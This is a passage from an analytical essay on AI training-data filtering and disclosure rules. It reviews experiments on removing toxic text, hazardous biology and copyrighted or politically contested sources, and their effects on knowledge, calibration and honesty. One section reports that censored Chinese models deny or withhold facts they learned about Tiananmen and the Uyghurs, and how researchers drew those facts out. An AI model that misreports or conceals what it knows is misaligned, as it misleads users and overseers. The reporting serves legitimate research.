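Li and colleagues claim to give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text, but their models are too small to support so strong a conclusion. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, which could explain some of the improvement in general knowledge. C4 is also unusually clean. A developer that trains on a less filtered web crawl already has plenty of abusive text, so it might gain little from adding 4chan or lose little by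 dropping it.

Still, in both experiments, models were worse at recognizing toxic language when they had seen less of it. That supports premise 4 for forum moderation and similar tasks. A company could recover some of this ability by training a separate classifier on labeled examples, but the classifier may miss insults that its examples don't cover.

### Hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest case for leaving something out. It tests whether filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon, without making the model worse at anything else. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones did not have less training.

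The team measured hazardous knowledge with questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for it. Many models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and always choosing the longest answer on this test gives a score of 46 percent. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

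On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but by a smaller margin. The team saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology, and filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training. Later attempts to teach the filtered models the missing material were much less successful than similar attempts on models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

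That resistance matters most for open-weight models, where a lasting safeguard seems well worth losing some knowledge of biology. A disclosure rule that encouraged developers to filter this material would do some good.

The experiment is also the clearest confirmation of premise 4. The safeguard works because a model trained without text on a subject knows much less about it. Legitimate users lose the same knowledge, and part of what the test counts as dangerous has ordinary uses. For example, one group of questions concerns viral vectors, the modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. The experiment found no apparent loss in subjects outside biology, but that would not reassure someone developing a vaccine.

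The simplest version of the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. It deleted every document with at least two words from a list of suspect terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, the researchers tried running the flagged documents through a classifier, and almost half passed. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, which is reasonable for weapons but would be hard to defend for history or politics.

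Frontier models might behave differently. A more capable model could infer some of the missing knowledge from related science left in the training data, and a much larger corpus would also contain more hazardous documents that the filter missed. But a large company could afford a more accurate classifier, which would remove less legitimate biology.

### Why an average can hide a loss

Fan and colleagues' opt-out experiment and O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment each removed about 8 percent of the training text, but only the biology filter had a large effect. The main difference is that the opt-out experiment removed text by source, while the biology experiment removed it by subject.

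Filtering out a subject can eliminate facts that would probably survive random removal. If a fact appears in *n* documents and a developer removes each one independently with probability *f*, the chance of losing every copy is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. If a developer removes 8 percent of documents at random, a fact that appears in only one document has an 8 percent chance of being lost, while a fact that appears in five has a chance of about three in a million. But a filter that catches 95 percent of documents on a subject has a 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77 percent, chance of removing all five copies.

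Removing one newspaper's website is closer to removing text at random than to removing a whole subject, because other sites report the same events. A developer that drops a source for fear of exposure will usually lose little if it can keep the other coverage. It risks losing more if it removes everything about a controversial subject, or if the dropped source was the only one.

Standard benchmarks are bad at detecting such losses. MMLU, one of the tests used in several of these experiments, covers 57 subjects. If a model's score in one subject fell by 20 points, its average across subjects would fall by only 0.35 points. Fan and colleagues did not treat even a 5.3-point difference between their two main models on Winogrande as meaningful, so a severe loss in one subject could be mistaken for noise. MMLU also omits many subjects, such as the history of a small country.

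A test needs enough questions and a capable enough model to detect what is lost when material is left out. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on blocked sites got 28.9 percent right and the one trained without them got 27.5 percent, which they interpret as a loss of specific knowledge. But the gap is only 14 questions and could easily be due to chance. Guessing would also score about 25 percent, so even the model trained on blocked sites had learned little about these events, and leaving those sites out could not have lowered the score much.

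Larger models did far better on these questions. GPT-4o answered 89.8 percent correctly and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7 percent, without being given the articles. They may have trained on the articles, learned about the events elsewhere or reasoned their way to the answers. A fair test of what a frontier model loses would compare two frontier models, one trained with the contested text and one trained without it. A large developer could train such a pair, but it would be extremely expensive.

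### What can replace the missing text

A model can learn the main points of an excluded work without any effort by the developer, because other websites republish articles, summarize books and discuss research. Jia and Nagaraj's results suggest that this works best for popular books. Machine-written substitutes, such as the Olmo 3 team's mathematics data, are better for teaching skills than rare facts.

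A license replaces more of the missing material because the developer gets the full text. Fan and colleagues' medical experiment suggests that a company could still benefit from adding licensed text near the end of training, so it could start training before its lawyers finished negotiating. Licensing is most useful for recent books, journals and newspapers whose owners are willing to license them.

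Retrieval supplies a document when a user asks a question, for example through web search, so the model doesn't need to have learned its contents. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of research papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. In Fan and colleagues' news test, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 91.7 to 99.0 percent when it was given the article.

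A model trained without hazardous scientific material can still use dangerous information that someone else provides. This ability also has a legitimate use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that controls access to its model could let trusted users consult a restricted database through it. A vaccine researcher could then get help that the company withholds from the public.

Retrieval is a poor replacement for training on controversial material. A moderation system has to detect that an innocent-looking phrase is an insult before it can look the phrase up. Retrieval also works only if the document stays online and a search engine finds it. A user who has never heard of a suppressed event won't ask about it, and a model trained without material on the event is unlikely to bring it up.

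### Politically contested text

None of these experiments removed leaked cables, banned histories or similar material. In the closest result, Fan and colleagues found that a small model did no worse on political claims when more than a thousand news publishers were left out of its training data. Those claims came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and many other websites discuss American politics freely. Records of a massacre that a government has hidden for decades may survive in only a few archives and memoirs, perhaps in a single language. If a developer left out the whole subject, the biology experiment would be a better guide to the effect than the newspaper experiment.

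Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training two models of moderate size, one with documents about a suppressed event and one without, and asking both about details that appear only in eyewitness accounts. They would need to ask in several languages, since a filter may work well in one and badly in another.

| Material left out | Measured loss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted books and newspapers | About 6 percent of the average score in Norwegian models trained from scratch, but very little in models that started from Mistral 7B; weaker recall of obscure books in large commercial models | Moderate for small languages and for recall of particular books; weak for the general ability of frontier models |
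| Websites that block AI crawlers | None on average; small losses in medicine and in facts from tables and lists | Moderate for small models; weak for large ones |
| All text without an open license | None on average against older models with the same training budget, but weaker everyday common sense | Moderate for up to two trillion tokens of training; untested at the scale of frontier models |
| Offensive text | Poorer recognition of toxic language and lower scores in question answering; toxic output sometimes harder to suppress | Moderate, from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer |
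| Hazardous biology | Knowledge of the filtered subject at or near chance on the stricter test; no apparent loss outside biology | Strong for models with about seven billion parameters; weak on the cost to legitimate research |
| Politically contested text | Not measured directly | Very weak; the least studied of these kinds |

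## What missing material does to calibration and honesty

A model trained without documents on dangerous viruses knows less about them, as the biology experiment confirmed. Premise 5 is that this loss also makes the model worse calibrated or less honest, but that does not necessarily follow. If someone asks a model how many people died in a massacre that a government has tried to hide, and the model replies that it doesn't know, it only lacks knowledge. If it gives a wrong figure and is almost certain of it, it has misjudged how much it knows. If it has learned the right figure but gives the official one, it is misreporting what it knows.

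Leaving out a source directly causes only a gap in the model's knowledge. The remaining text partly determines whether the model's confidence is also miscalibrated. How the developer trains the model afterwards mostly determines whether it misreports what it knows.

### How researchers measure calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they predict a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, although the forecasts are useless. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated and know very little. Similarly, a model that lost half its knowledge of virology would stay calibrated if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy.

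To measure a language model's calibration, researchers need a number for its confidence. They can use the probability the model assigns to an answer, or ask it to state a percentage. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead asked the model each question many times and grouped its answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

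The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 90 to 100 percent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (*n*<sub>m</sub> / *n*) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

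Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number in bin *m*. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

### A gap that leaves no trace

Suppose a country's newspapers, textbooks and websites all repeat 100 claims about its recent history. Eighty are true. The other 20 are false, but only some exiles' memoirs and leaked files refute them, and the developer has left those out of the training data. In the remaining text the false claims look just like the true ones, so the model gives each claim 95 percent confidence. It is right 80 times, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15, meaning it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Nobody could discover this from the training data, which contains no disagreement about the claims.

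A general test would probably miss the problem as well. Suppose the 100 claims are part of a 10,000-question test. The model is also 95 percent confident about the other 9,900, and gets exactly 95 percent of them right. Its accuracy on the whole test is 94.85 percent, so its ECE is only 0.0015. If a developer did know about the problem, it could lower the model's confidence in the 100 claims to 80 percent. The model would then be calibrated on them, but its confidence would still be the same for the 20 false claims as for the 80 true ones.

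Pretraining normally corrects overconfidence because it penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the text that comes next. If a model is 70 percent confident on questions where it is right only 60 percent of the time, it could reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. But this works only if the training text shows that the model is wrong. In the example, no remaining document contradicts the 20 false claims, so nothing in pretraining would lower the model's confidence in them. The theory also assumes that the subject of a test makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining corpus, which would not be true of a subject the developer had removed.

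The harm in this example depends on the excluded sources being right. If the memoirs were forgeries and the claims they attacked were true, including them could have made the model doubt true statements, so leaving them out would improve its calibration. Controversial collections contain plenty of errors, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models can reproduce factual errors in their training data.

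### Gaps a model can notice

A model is in a better position when its corpus contains almost nothing on a subject. If it is asked repeatedly who was mayor of a small town in 1950, it may give a different name each time. No name comes up often enough to indicate high confidence, so the model could abstain.

There is good evidence that gaps of this kind affect the probabilities a model assigns to text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese, the old literary language, and gave it descriptions of 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. The model's perplexity, which is higher for text it assigns a lower probability, was 2.39 times as high for the invented events. The same test also distinguished real events from invented ones in English models and in the largest of three Japanese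 models, but not in the two smaller ones.

Perplexity was higher still, at 4.24 times the level for real events, when the researchers gave a real historical figure a fictional deed, such as a poet who presented the art of flying at his examination. If a developer removed every account of something a famous leader really did, the model might assign a true description of it a similarly low probability. A user who pasted in an accurate account might then get a response that it was probably false. That would be worse than the model lacking information about the event, but nobody has tested whether it happens.

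Researchers have studied rare facts more than removed ones. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many documents in a corpus mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

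The team then trained a smaller model twice, once on the C4 dataset and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. Dropping the only ten documents about an obscure event may therefore make little difference to a small model, which would not have learned much from them anyway. Larger models do better, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review, describes persistent failures on rare, specialized and cultural knowledge. Kandpal's team measured accuracy, not confidence, so its experiment supports premise 4 but does not settle premise 5.

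### Why calibrated models make things up

Kalai and Vempala connect rare facts to hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements. Their result covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from anything else it has learned. In simplified form, it is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The share of facts that appear exactly once in a corpus can be used to estimate how many facts the corpus is missing, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that matches the patterns of real text must give some probability to facts it has not seen. It has no way to separate true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so most of the unseen statements it produces are false. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the theory predicts that a model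 fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Leaving out a source can raise that share. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only one for that person, so the share is 20 percent. A developer then drops a source with 10 million statements, each about a different person whose birthday is stated exactly once elsewhere in the corpus. Those 10 million other statements become the only ones for those people. Now 30 million of the remaining 90 million statements are the only one for a person, and the share rises to 33 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes that the corpus is a random sample, and a developer that avoids controversy does not remove text at random.

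*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the theory in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations.

That trade-off complicates premise 5, which treats calibration as plainly good. In this theory, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match the text it was trained to imitate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in this sense. A model can also match a one-sided corpus perfectly and still be 15 points overconfident about the world. Users care whether the model's confidence matches the truth, and calibration in this sense guarantees that only if the corpus is accurate and representative.

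### Later training and overconfidence

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining, and this later training has a large effect on confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave partial credit.

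"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90 percent sure.

This would discourage blind guesses about small-town mayors, but it would not help with the 20 false claims. The model is 95 percent confident in all 100 claims, so it would answer every question, for an expected score of 95 − (5 × 9) = 50 points. Its actual score would be 80 − (20 × 9) = −100, compared with zero if it had abstained on every question.

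Several recent measurements show how much later training can change calibration even when the pretraining corpus stays the same. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models tuned to follow instructions and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably well calibrated.

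*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked one Chinese model, Qwen3-8B, through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for correct answers. The model got better at reasoning, but its average confidence on a set of competition math problems rose from about 88 percent to more than 98 percent, and its calibration error grew from 0.312 to 0.362. The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes research finding that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's.

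Developers can repair much of this. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and reduced its average ECE to 0.034 across seven tests. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that training a model to produce a confidence estimate with each answer improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

So if a released model is overconfident, missing sources are not necessarily the cause. But these repairs depend on someone knowing the right answers. If the developer's answer key came from the same newspapers and textbooks as the corpus, it would contain the same 20 false claims, and training against it would reward the model for high confidence in them.

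### Removing one side of a dispute

No study appears to have measured a model's calibration before and after removing one side of a dispute from its training data. That experiment would be the most useful test of premise 5.

The closest study is *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026). The researchers wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half had a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, such as the person's university. The researchers then trained four existing models, with one to four billion parameters, on all the biographies, and trained fresh copies of the same models without the contradicting biographies.

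They tracked entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a model puts all its probability on one continuation. In GPT-2 XL, one of the four models, entropy fell at the same rate through most of the layers, the successive stages of processing a prompt, whether or not the training data contained the contradictions. In the last few layers, entropy kept falling toward zero in the model trained on one version but rose in the model trained on both. The other three models followed the same pattern.

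Removing one side therefore made these models more certain, as assumed in the worked example. But the people were fictional and neither biography was true, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the certainty was misplaced. The two versions were also evenly matched. In a real dispute, there may be a handful of memoirs and thousands of official accounts, and a model trained on both might still strongly favor the majority view. Suppose a false claim appears 995 times and its refutation five times. A model that copied those frequencies would give the false claim a probability of 99.5 percent, so including the refutation would hardly improve its calibration.

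Models may do better than repeat claims in proportion to how often they appear in the training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. Its experiments used mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. A model might favor correct mathematics because it follows general rules, but no such rule determines how many people died in a massacre. A rare refutation could still matter if it leads the model to treat the question as disputed, even if the model's preferred answer stays the same.

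A direct test of how missing material affects calibration looks feasible. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains models to judge their chances of answering correctly, using the same questions with different evidence in the prompt. Researchers could instead vary the pretraining corpus, training one copy of a model on both sides of a dispute, a copy on each side alone and a copy on neither. They would need many disputes that later evidence settled, for example when a government opened its archives, and would have to keep that evidence out of every corpus. They could then compute each copy's expected calibration error (ECE). They would also need to vary how often each side appears, since the results might be quite different when the corpus contains a balanced debate than when it contains a few dissenting memoirs.

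### Three cases of honesty

Honesty depends on what a model's internal information supports, so misleading training data can make an honest model wrong, while a dishonest model can still be right by luck. The effect of missing material on honesty depends on what the model has learned and what it claims.

A model that never saw a fact is dishonest if it presents a guess as knowledge instead of saying it doesn't know. Pretraining alone doesn't seem to teach models to admit ignorance. Chen and colleagues found phrases of uncertainty in 8.3 percent of their Classical Chinese model's answers to familiar questions but only 3.5 percent of its answers to unfamiliar ones. They treat this difference as suggestive because it comes from repeated snapshots of one training run. The model probably learned the pattern from old texts in which officials often began with "this foolish minister does not know"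 out of politeness, then answered in detail.

That study tested eight models in three languages, and none expressed uncertainty in a way that reflected its actual knowledge. Excluding a source leaves a model with more questions it can't answer reliably, but whether it answers them with false confidence depends on its later training. A developer could exclude a whole archive and still have an honest model if it trained the model to abstain from such questions.

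**A model that has learned a fact and denies it** is plainly dishonest. Chinese models with downloadable weights provide natural examples that researchers can study directly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored American model and checked by another.

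The smaller Qwen model gave 26 percent of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73 percent. The fine-tuning could not have taught it those facts, so they must have come from its earlier training. The models were also good at recognizing their own false answers when the researchers presented them as another model's. Simpler techniques also drew more facts from larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

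The researchers picked questions that Qwen answered badly, so the 26 percent is not typical of these models' answers on Chinese politics. The remaining 27 percent also doesn't measure what was missing from the corpus, because the model may have known some of those facts without revealing them, or may have been too small to remember them.

Other studies suggest that these models recognize the subjects they avoid. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) asked Chinese models to classify political requests instead of carrying them out. Three completed the task, and they correctly classified 95.2 percent of the mildest criticism as unlikely to mobilize anyone, so misunderstanding does not explain why they refuse so many requests. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), models that all detected the same sensitive content responded to it in very different ways, and their responses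 changed with the language of the question.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests about harmless claims but only 18 percent of those about claims critical of China. Some of the blocking happens outside the model, as with Kimi K3, where the company's filter blocked 55 of 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer.

The dishonesty in these cases comes from training a model to deny or withhold what it has already learned. The Qwen models had evidently learned the facts despite China's rules on filtering training data. If the developers had removed every account of Tiananmen, the models would have had nothing to lie about and would have been more honest by the strict definition. Their users would have been worse off, though, because researchers can recover knowledge that a model withholds but not knowledge it never had. This is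 a serious problem for premise 5, since excluding material can make a model both less knowledgeable and less dishonest.

**A model that presents a partial record as complete** is the hardest to judge. Suppose a user asks what historians know about the massacre, and the model summarizes the official account without mentioning any other. If its training data contains no other account, the model isn't withholding one. But it is dishonest if it adds that historians agree when the data contains signs that they don't, such as a review of a memoir that is itself missing from the data, or a remark that the archives are closed. Without such signs, the model has no basis for warning the user that the record may be incomplete.

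A developer that knows what it removed could train the model to say that its sources on the subject are incomplete. A developer that removed the memoirs to avoid controversy and then advertised the model as comprehensive would be misleading its users, even if the model honestly reported all it had learned. This is the most plausible way for exclusion to damage honesty, and testing the model alone could not detect it.

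### Asking a model about its training data

A base model has no particular way of knowing what it was trained on, so asking it may not reveal such gaps. It can learn about its corpus only from documents that describe it, and when a developer leaves text out, that does not create a record of the omission.

Historical language models, which developers try to train only on text from before a certain year, illustrate the difficulty. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose training text was supposed to end in 1840. The first version's corpus turned out to effectively end in 1644, but it also contained scattered material from the twentieth century. When Liu gave the model a list of imperial reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign, which began in 1851.

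Liu built a cleaner corpus of 12,262 books, trained a new model on it, and tested the model on chronicles written later. Events after 1840 were about 38 percent harder for the model to predict than events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. The difficulty increased gradually from the 1820s, because the court records that supplied much of the corpus ended in 1820. The test could therefore locate a broad gap in the model's sources but not an exact cutoff.

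An audit of the books then found later material that the cleaning had missed, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the model had revealed this material, even though the model was small and built by one careful researcher.

Commercial models can state a cutoff date or describe their training data in general terms, but usually because the developer has taught them what to say. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that if a developer trains a model to say that it is not conscious, the statement is no evidence either way. By the same reasoning, a trained statement that a model learned from "diverse public sources" is no evidence about its training data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes more generally that released models lack self-knowledge, but leaves open whether they could acquire it.

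*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that models trained to report on themselves could describe habits they had picked up in fine-tuning, such as "I tend to say things that are not true". This may not extend to excluded sources, because a habit affects everything the model writes, while leaving out one memoir affects almost nothing. A developer could teach a model to recite an accurate list of excluded sources, but users would still be relying on the developer's list.

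### The case for a narrower, documented model

Supporters of disclosure can accept that it leads developers to exclude some material and still argue that users end up less misled. If people know what a model's training data lacks, they can discount its answers on those subjects. A model trained on broader but undisclosed sources may cover more, but its users can't tell which answers to treat with caution.

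TypewriterLM is an example of a narrow model with clear limits. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and published a description of the corpus, so anyone who reads it knows not to rely on the model for the First World War. By contrast, they cite research showing that modern models' effective cutoff dates differ from the ones their developers report. When TypewriterLM turned out to contain information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, the researchers traced the leak to a publication that the archive had dated by the year its series began, which they could do only because they had the corpus.

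The narrowness also limits what the model knows. The best version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated only 6.2 percent of the pre-1913 events in the team's test. Whether a narrow model misleads readers less than a broader one also depends on how they use its documentation. Suppose a narrow, documented model gets 20 of 100 contested claims wrong, while a broader, undocumented one gets 10 wrong. If readers believe everything, the narrow model misleads them twice as often. If users of the broader model catch none of its errors, the narrow model misleads readers less only when its documentation prompts them to catch more than half of its errors.

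We don't know whether readers would do that, but a warning probably works better inside the answer than in a document on the developer's website. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 404 participants. When an AI system wrote "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less readily and did better on their task. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A developer that knows its corpus has little material on some subject could therefore train the model to mention this weakness in the first person.

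The argument also requires documentation of what is missing, and the EU template largely leaves this out. Even with a precise list of exclusions, users would know only which subjects to check. In the example of the 100 claims, a reader who learned that the model lacked the exiles' memoirs would have good reason to doubt its account, but would still have to find the memoirs to learn which 20 claims were false.

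## How the form of disclosure changes the pressure

To judge a model's answers, users need to know which subjects its corpus covers poorly. A disclosure rule can require developers to report this without giving objectors much to act on, because objectors usually need the name of a source to punish a developer. The EU template instead requires large developers to name websites, but not to report how much text they used on a subject or what lawful text they filtered out.

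Copyright owners complicate this. They also need names, and they have a right to act on what they learn.

| Form of disclosure | Who sees it | How specific it is | What can follow | Whether omissions show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sources by domain | Anyone | Names websites | Lawsuits, boycotts, political pressure | Only if a reader expected to find a particular site |
| Summary by category | Anyone | Kinds of text, sometimes with amounts | Little, because it names no source | Yes, if the categories are fixed and have amounts |
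| Confidential filing | A regulator | Whatever the regulator requests | Whatever the regulator can punish | Only to the regulator |
| Answers to rights holders' queries | The person who asks | Single works | Copyright suits | Only for the work in question |
| Access for vetted researchers | Approved researchers | The text itself | Published criticism, leaks | Yes, with an outside collection for comparison |
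| Delayed release | Anyone, but later | Up to a full list | Weaker boycotts, but still lawsuits | Depends on what the developer releases |
| Account of what was filtered out and why | Anyone | Kinds of text removed, with reasons | Demands to remove more or to restore some | Yes |

### Public lists and private answers

A domain list puts more pressure on developers than a summary by category, because anyone can search it and a single domain is enough to start a boycott. Many of the people the list is meant to help are still disappointed with it. The European Federation of Journalists complained that the template covers only the top 10 percent of scraped domains and lets companies avoid their obligations by invoking trade secrets.

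Summaries by category are even less useful to authors. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, points out that an author who learns that a dataset contains 11,000 books from a website still doesn't know which books they are. But a summary that includes amounts could be more useful to users than a list of names. A historian, for example, would learn more from the number of Uyghur documents in a corpus than from a million domain names.

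Developers could disclose training data to rights holders privately. PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content* describes the TRAIN Act, an American bill that would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records if they believed in good faith that it had trained on their work. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it could show otherwise. A foreign government or an angry customer could not use this procedure unless they owned the copyright to something in the corpus. The bill would therefore put pressure on developers over books and journalism but hardly any over hate speech or leaked cables.

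The penalties in such a system can be heavy. Crowell & Moring's *California's New AI Bill to Require Copyright Disclosure of Training Data* describes a proposal under which a copyright owner could ask a developer to list which of the owner's works it had used. The developer would have seven days to respond, then owe at least $1,000 for each day of delay. If 10,000 owners each waited an extra 30 days, the developer would owe at least $300 million. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* calls the requirements of the state's AB 412 onerous and warns that they would undermine innovation nationally.

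Answering accurately is also hard. Matulionyte notes that Common Crawl records a page's address and when it was collected, but is unlikely to identify the author, title or license. Some developers may no longer have the data. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that many AI companies keep no internal records of their training data because they fear the records could be used as evidence against them. A right to ask about training data would therefore need to come with a duty to keep records of it.

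### Confidential filing and research access

The EU already has a confidential way for developers to disclose how they chose their training data. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to document how they selected and processed their data, and any methods they used to detect unsuitable sources and reduce bias. The code's documentation form recommends 200 to 400 words for each answer. To see the answers, the AI Office must request them and state its legal basis and purpose, and it must keep them confidential. Companies that build products on the model can see the answer about processing, but not the others.

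A confidential filing can still put pressure on developers to exclude material. Chinese companies also file confidentially, and their regulator can suspend a service over what its training data contains. The EU form creates much less pressure because the AI Office has no list of forbidden opinions to enforce. But "unsuitable" is a broad word, and a company might filter more just to have something to report. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed limiting this duty to material that is more clearly unsuitable in law, such as child sexual abuse images. The final form mentions such images but is "not limited to" illegal content.

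Certification, another confidential option, could have a much worse effect. Matulionyte discusses Han's proposal for an official body to examine a developer's data and certify that the developer had cleared the rights to every item. This would protect trade secrets and personal information. But a developer that wanted the certificate would have to drop every page whose owner it could not identify, including much ordinary web text that courts might let it use.

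Vetted researchers could tell the public more by publishing counts and error rates while agreeing not to identify individual sites. Buick describes "gated access", in which people apply to see restricted parts of a dataset and the owner checks their credentials. The C4 auditors needed access to the documents to discover how much African American English the word list had removed, which no public summary would have revealed. The main drawbacks are the system's cost and the owner's power to turn away critics, though an independent body could decide who gets access instead.

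Delayed disclosure would weaken boycotts, since customers have little reason to leave a company over a model it no longer sells. It would do less to prevent lawsuits. American copyright claims generally expire after three years, but most federal appeals courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. A list published more than three years after the copying could therefore still lead to a suit.

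The EU has created a form of delayed release by giving developers until August 2027 to describe their older models. The European Commission also lets those developers leave gaps, with an explanation, if the information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve. A deliberate delay would work better if developers had to describe each corpus when they built it and publish the description later.

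### What happened to the proposal to report exclusions

In June 2024, before the AI Office had drafted a template, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation proposed one in *Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024). It would have required developers to explain how they filtered their data, why they chose those methods and how the filtering might have changed the result. The official draft, presented in January 2025 in the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), kept part of this requirement. Developers would have had to describe the content they considered "unwanted" and list the measures they took to avoid or remove it, such as blacklists and keywords.

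| Subject | Proposal, June 2024 | AI Office draft, January 2025 | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed material | Filtering methods, including cut-off points | Description of "unwanted" content and measures against it | General description of measures against illegal content |
| Reasons for filtering | Required | Not requested | Not requested |
| Effects of filtering | Required | Not requested | Not requested |
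| Mixture of sources | Percentage for each dataset | Total size for each type of source | Not requested |
| Languages and regions | Proportions, and steps taken to ensure diversity | General description | Languages covered, and other characteristics if readily available |

Almost none of the proposal became a public disclosure requirement. Open Future complained that a company could comply by writing that it had used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". The confidential form includes more of the proposal and covers data selection and bias, but only companies that follow the code use it, and the public can't read it.

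The European Commission said it required specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, and that it wanted to keep developers' exact curation methods confidential. This helps explain why it required so little disclosure about what developers exclude. An author has a legal right to object when a developer copies a book, but no right to have the book included. In the AI Office's consultation, rights holders and nonprofits wanted developers to list every work they used, while developers opposed disclosing how they treat data or their exact data mixture. Few participants had a direct legal interest in learning what developers had left out.

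The Commission has said it will monitor the template and revise it if necessary. Restoring the January question about unwanted content would be a modest start, though developers would still not have to give their reasons.

### How disclosure could widen a corpus

In the earlier model of a developer's decision, leaving out a controversial source costs nothing beyond the source's value. If the developer had to report the omission, it might lose customers or face criticism. Call that cost *e*. A developer that could neither license the source nor conceal its use would then include it if

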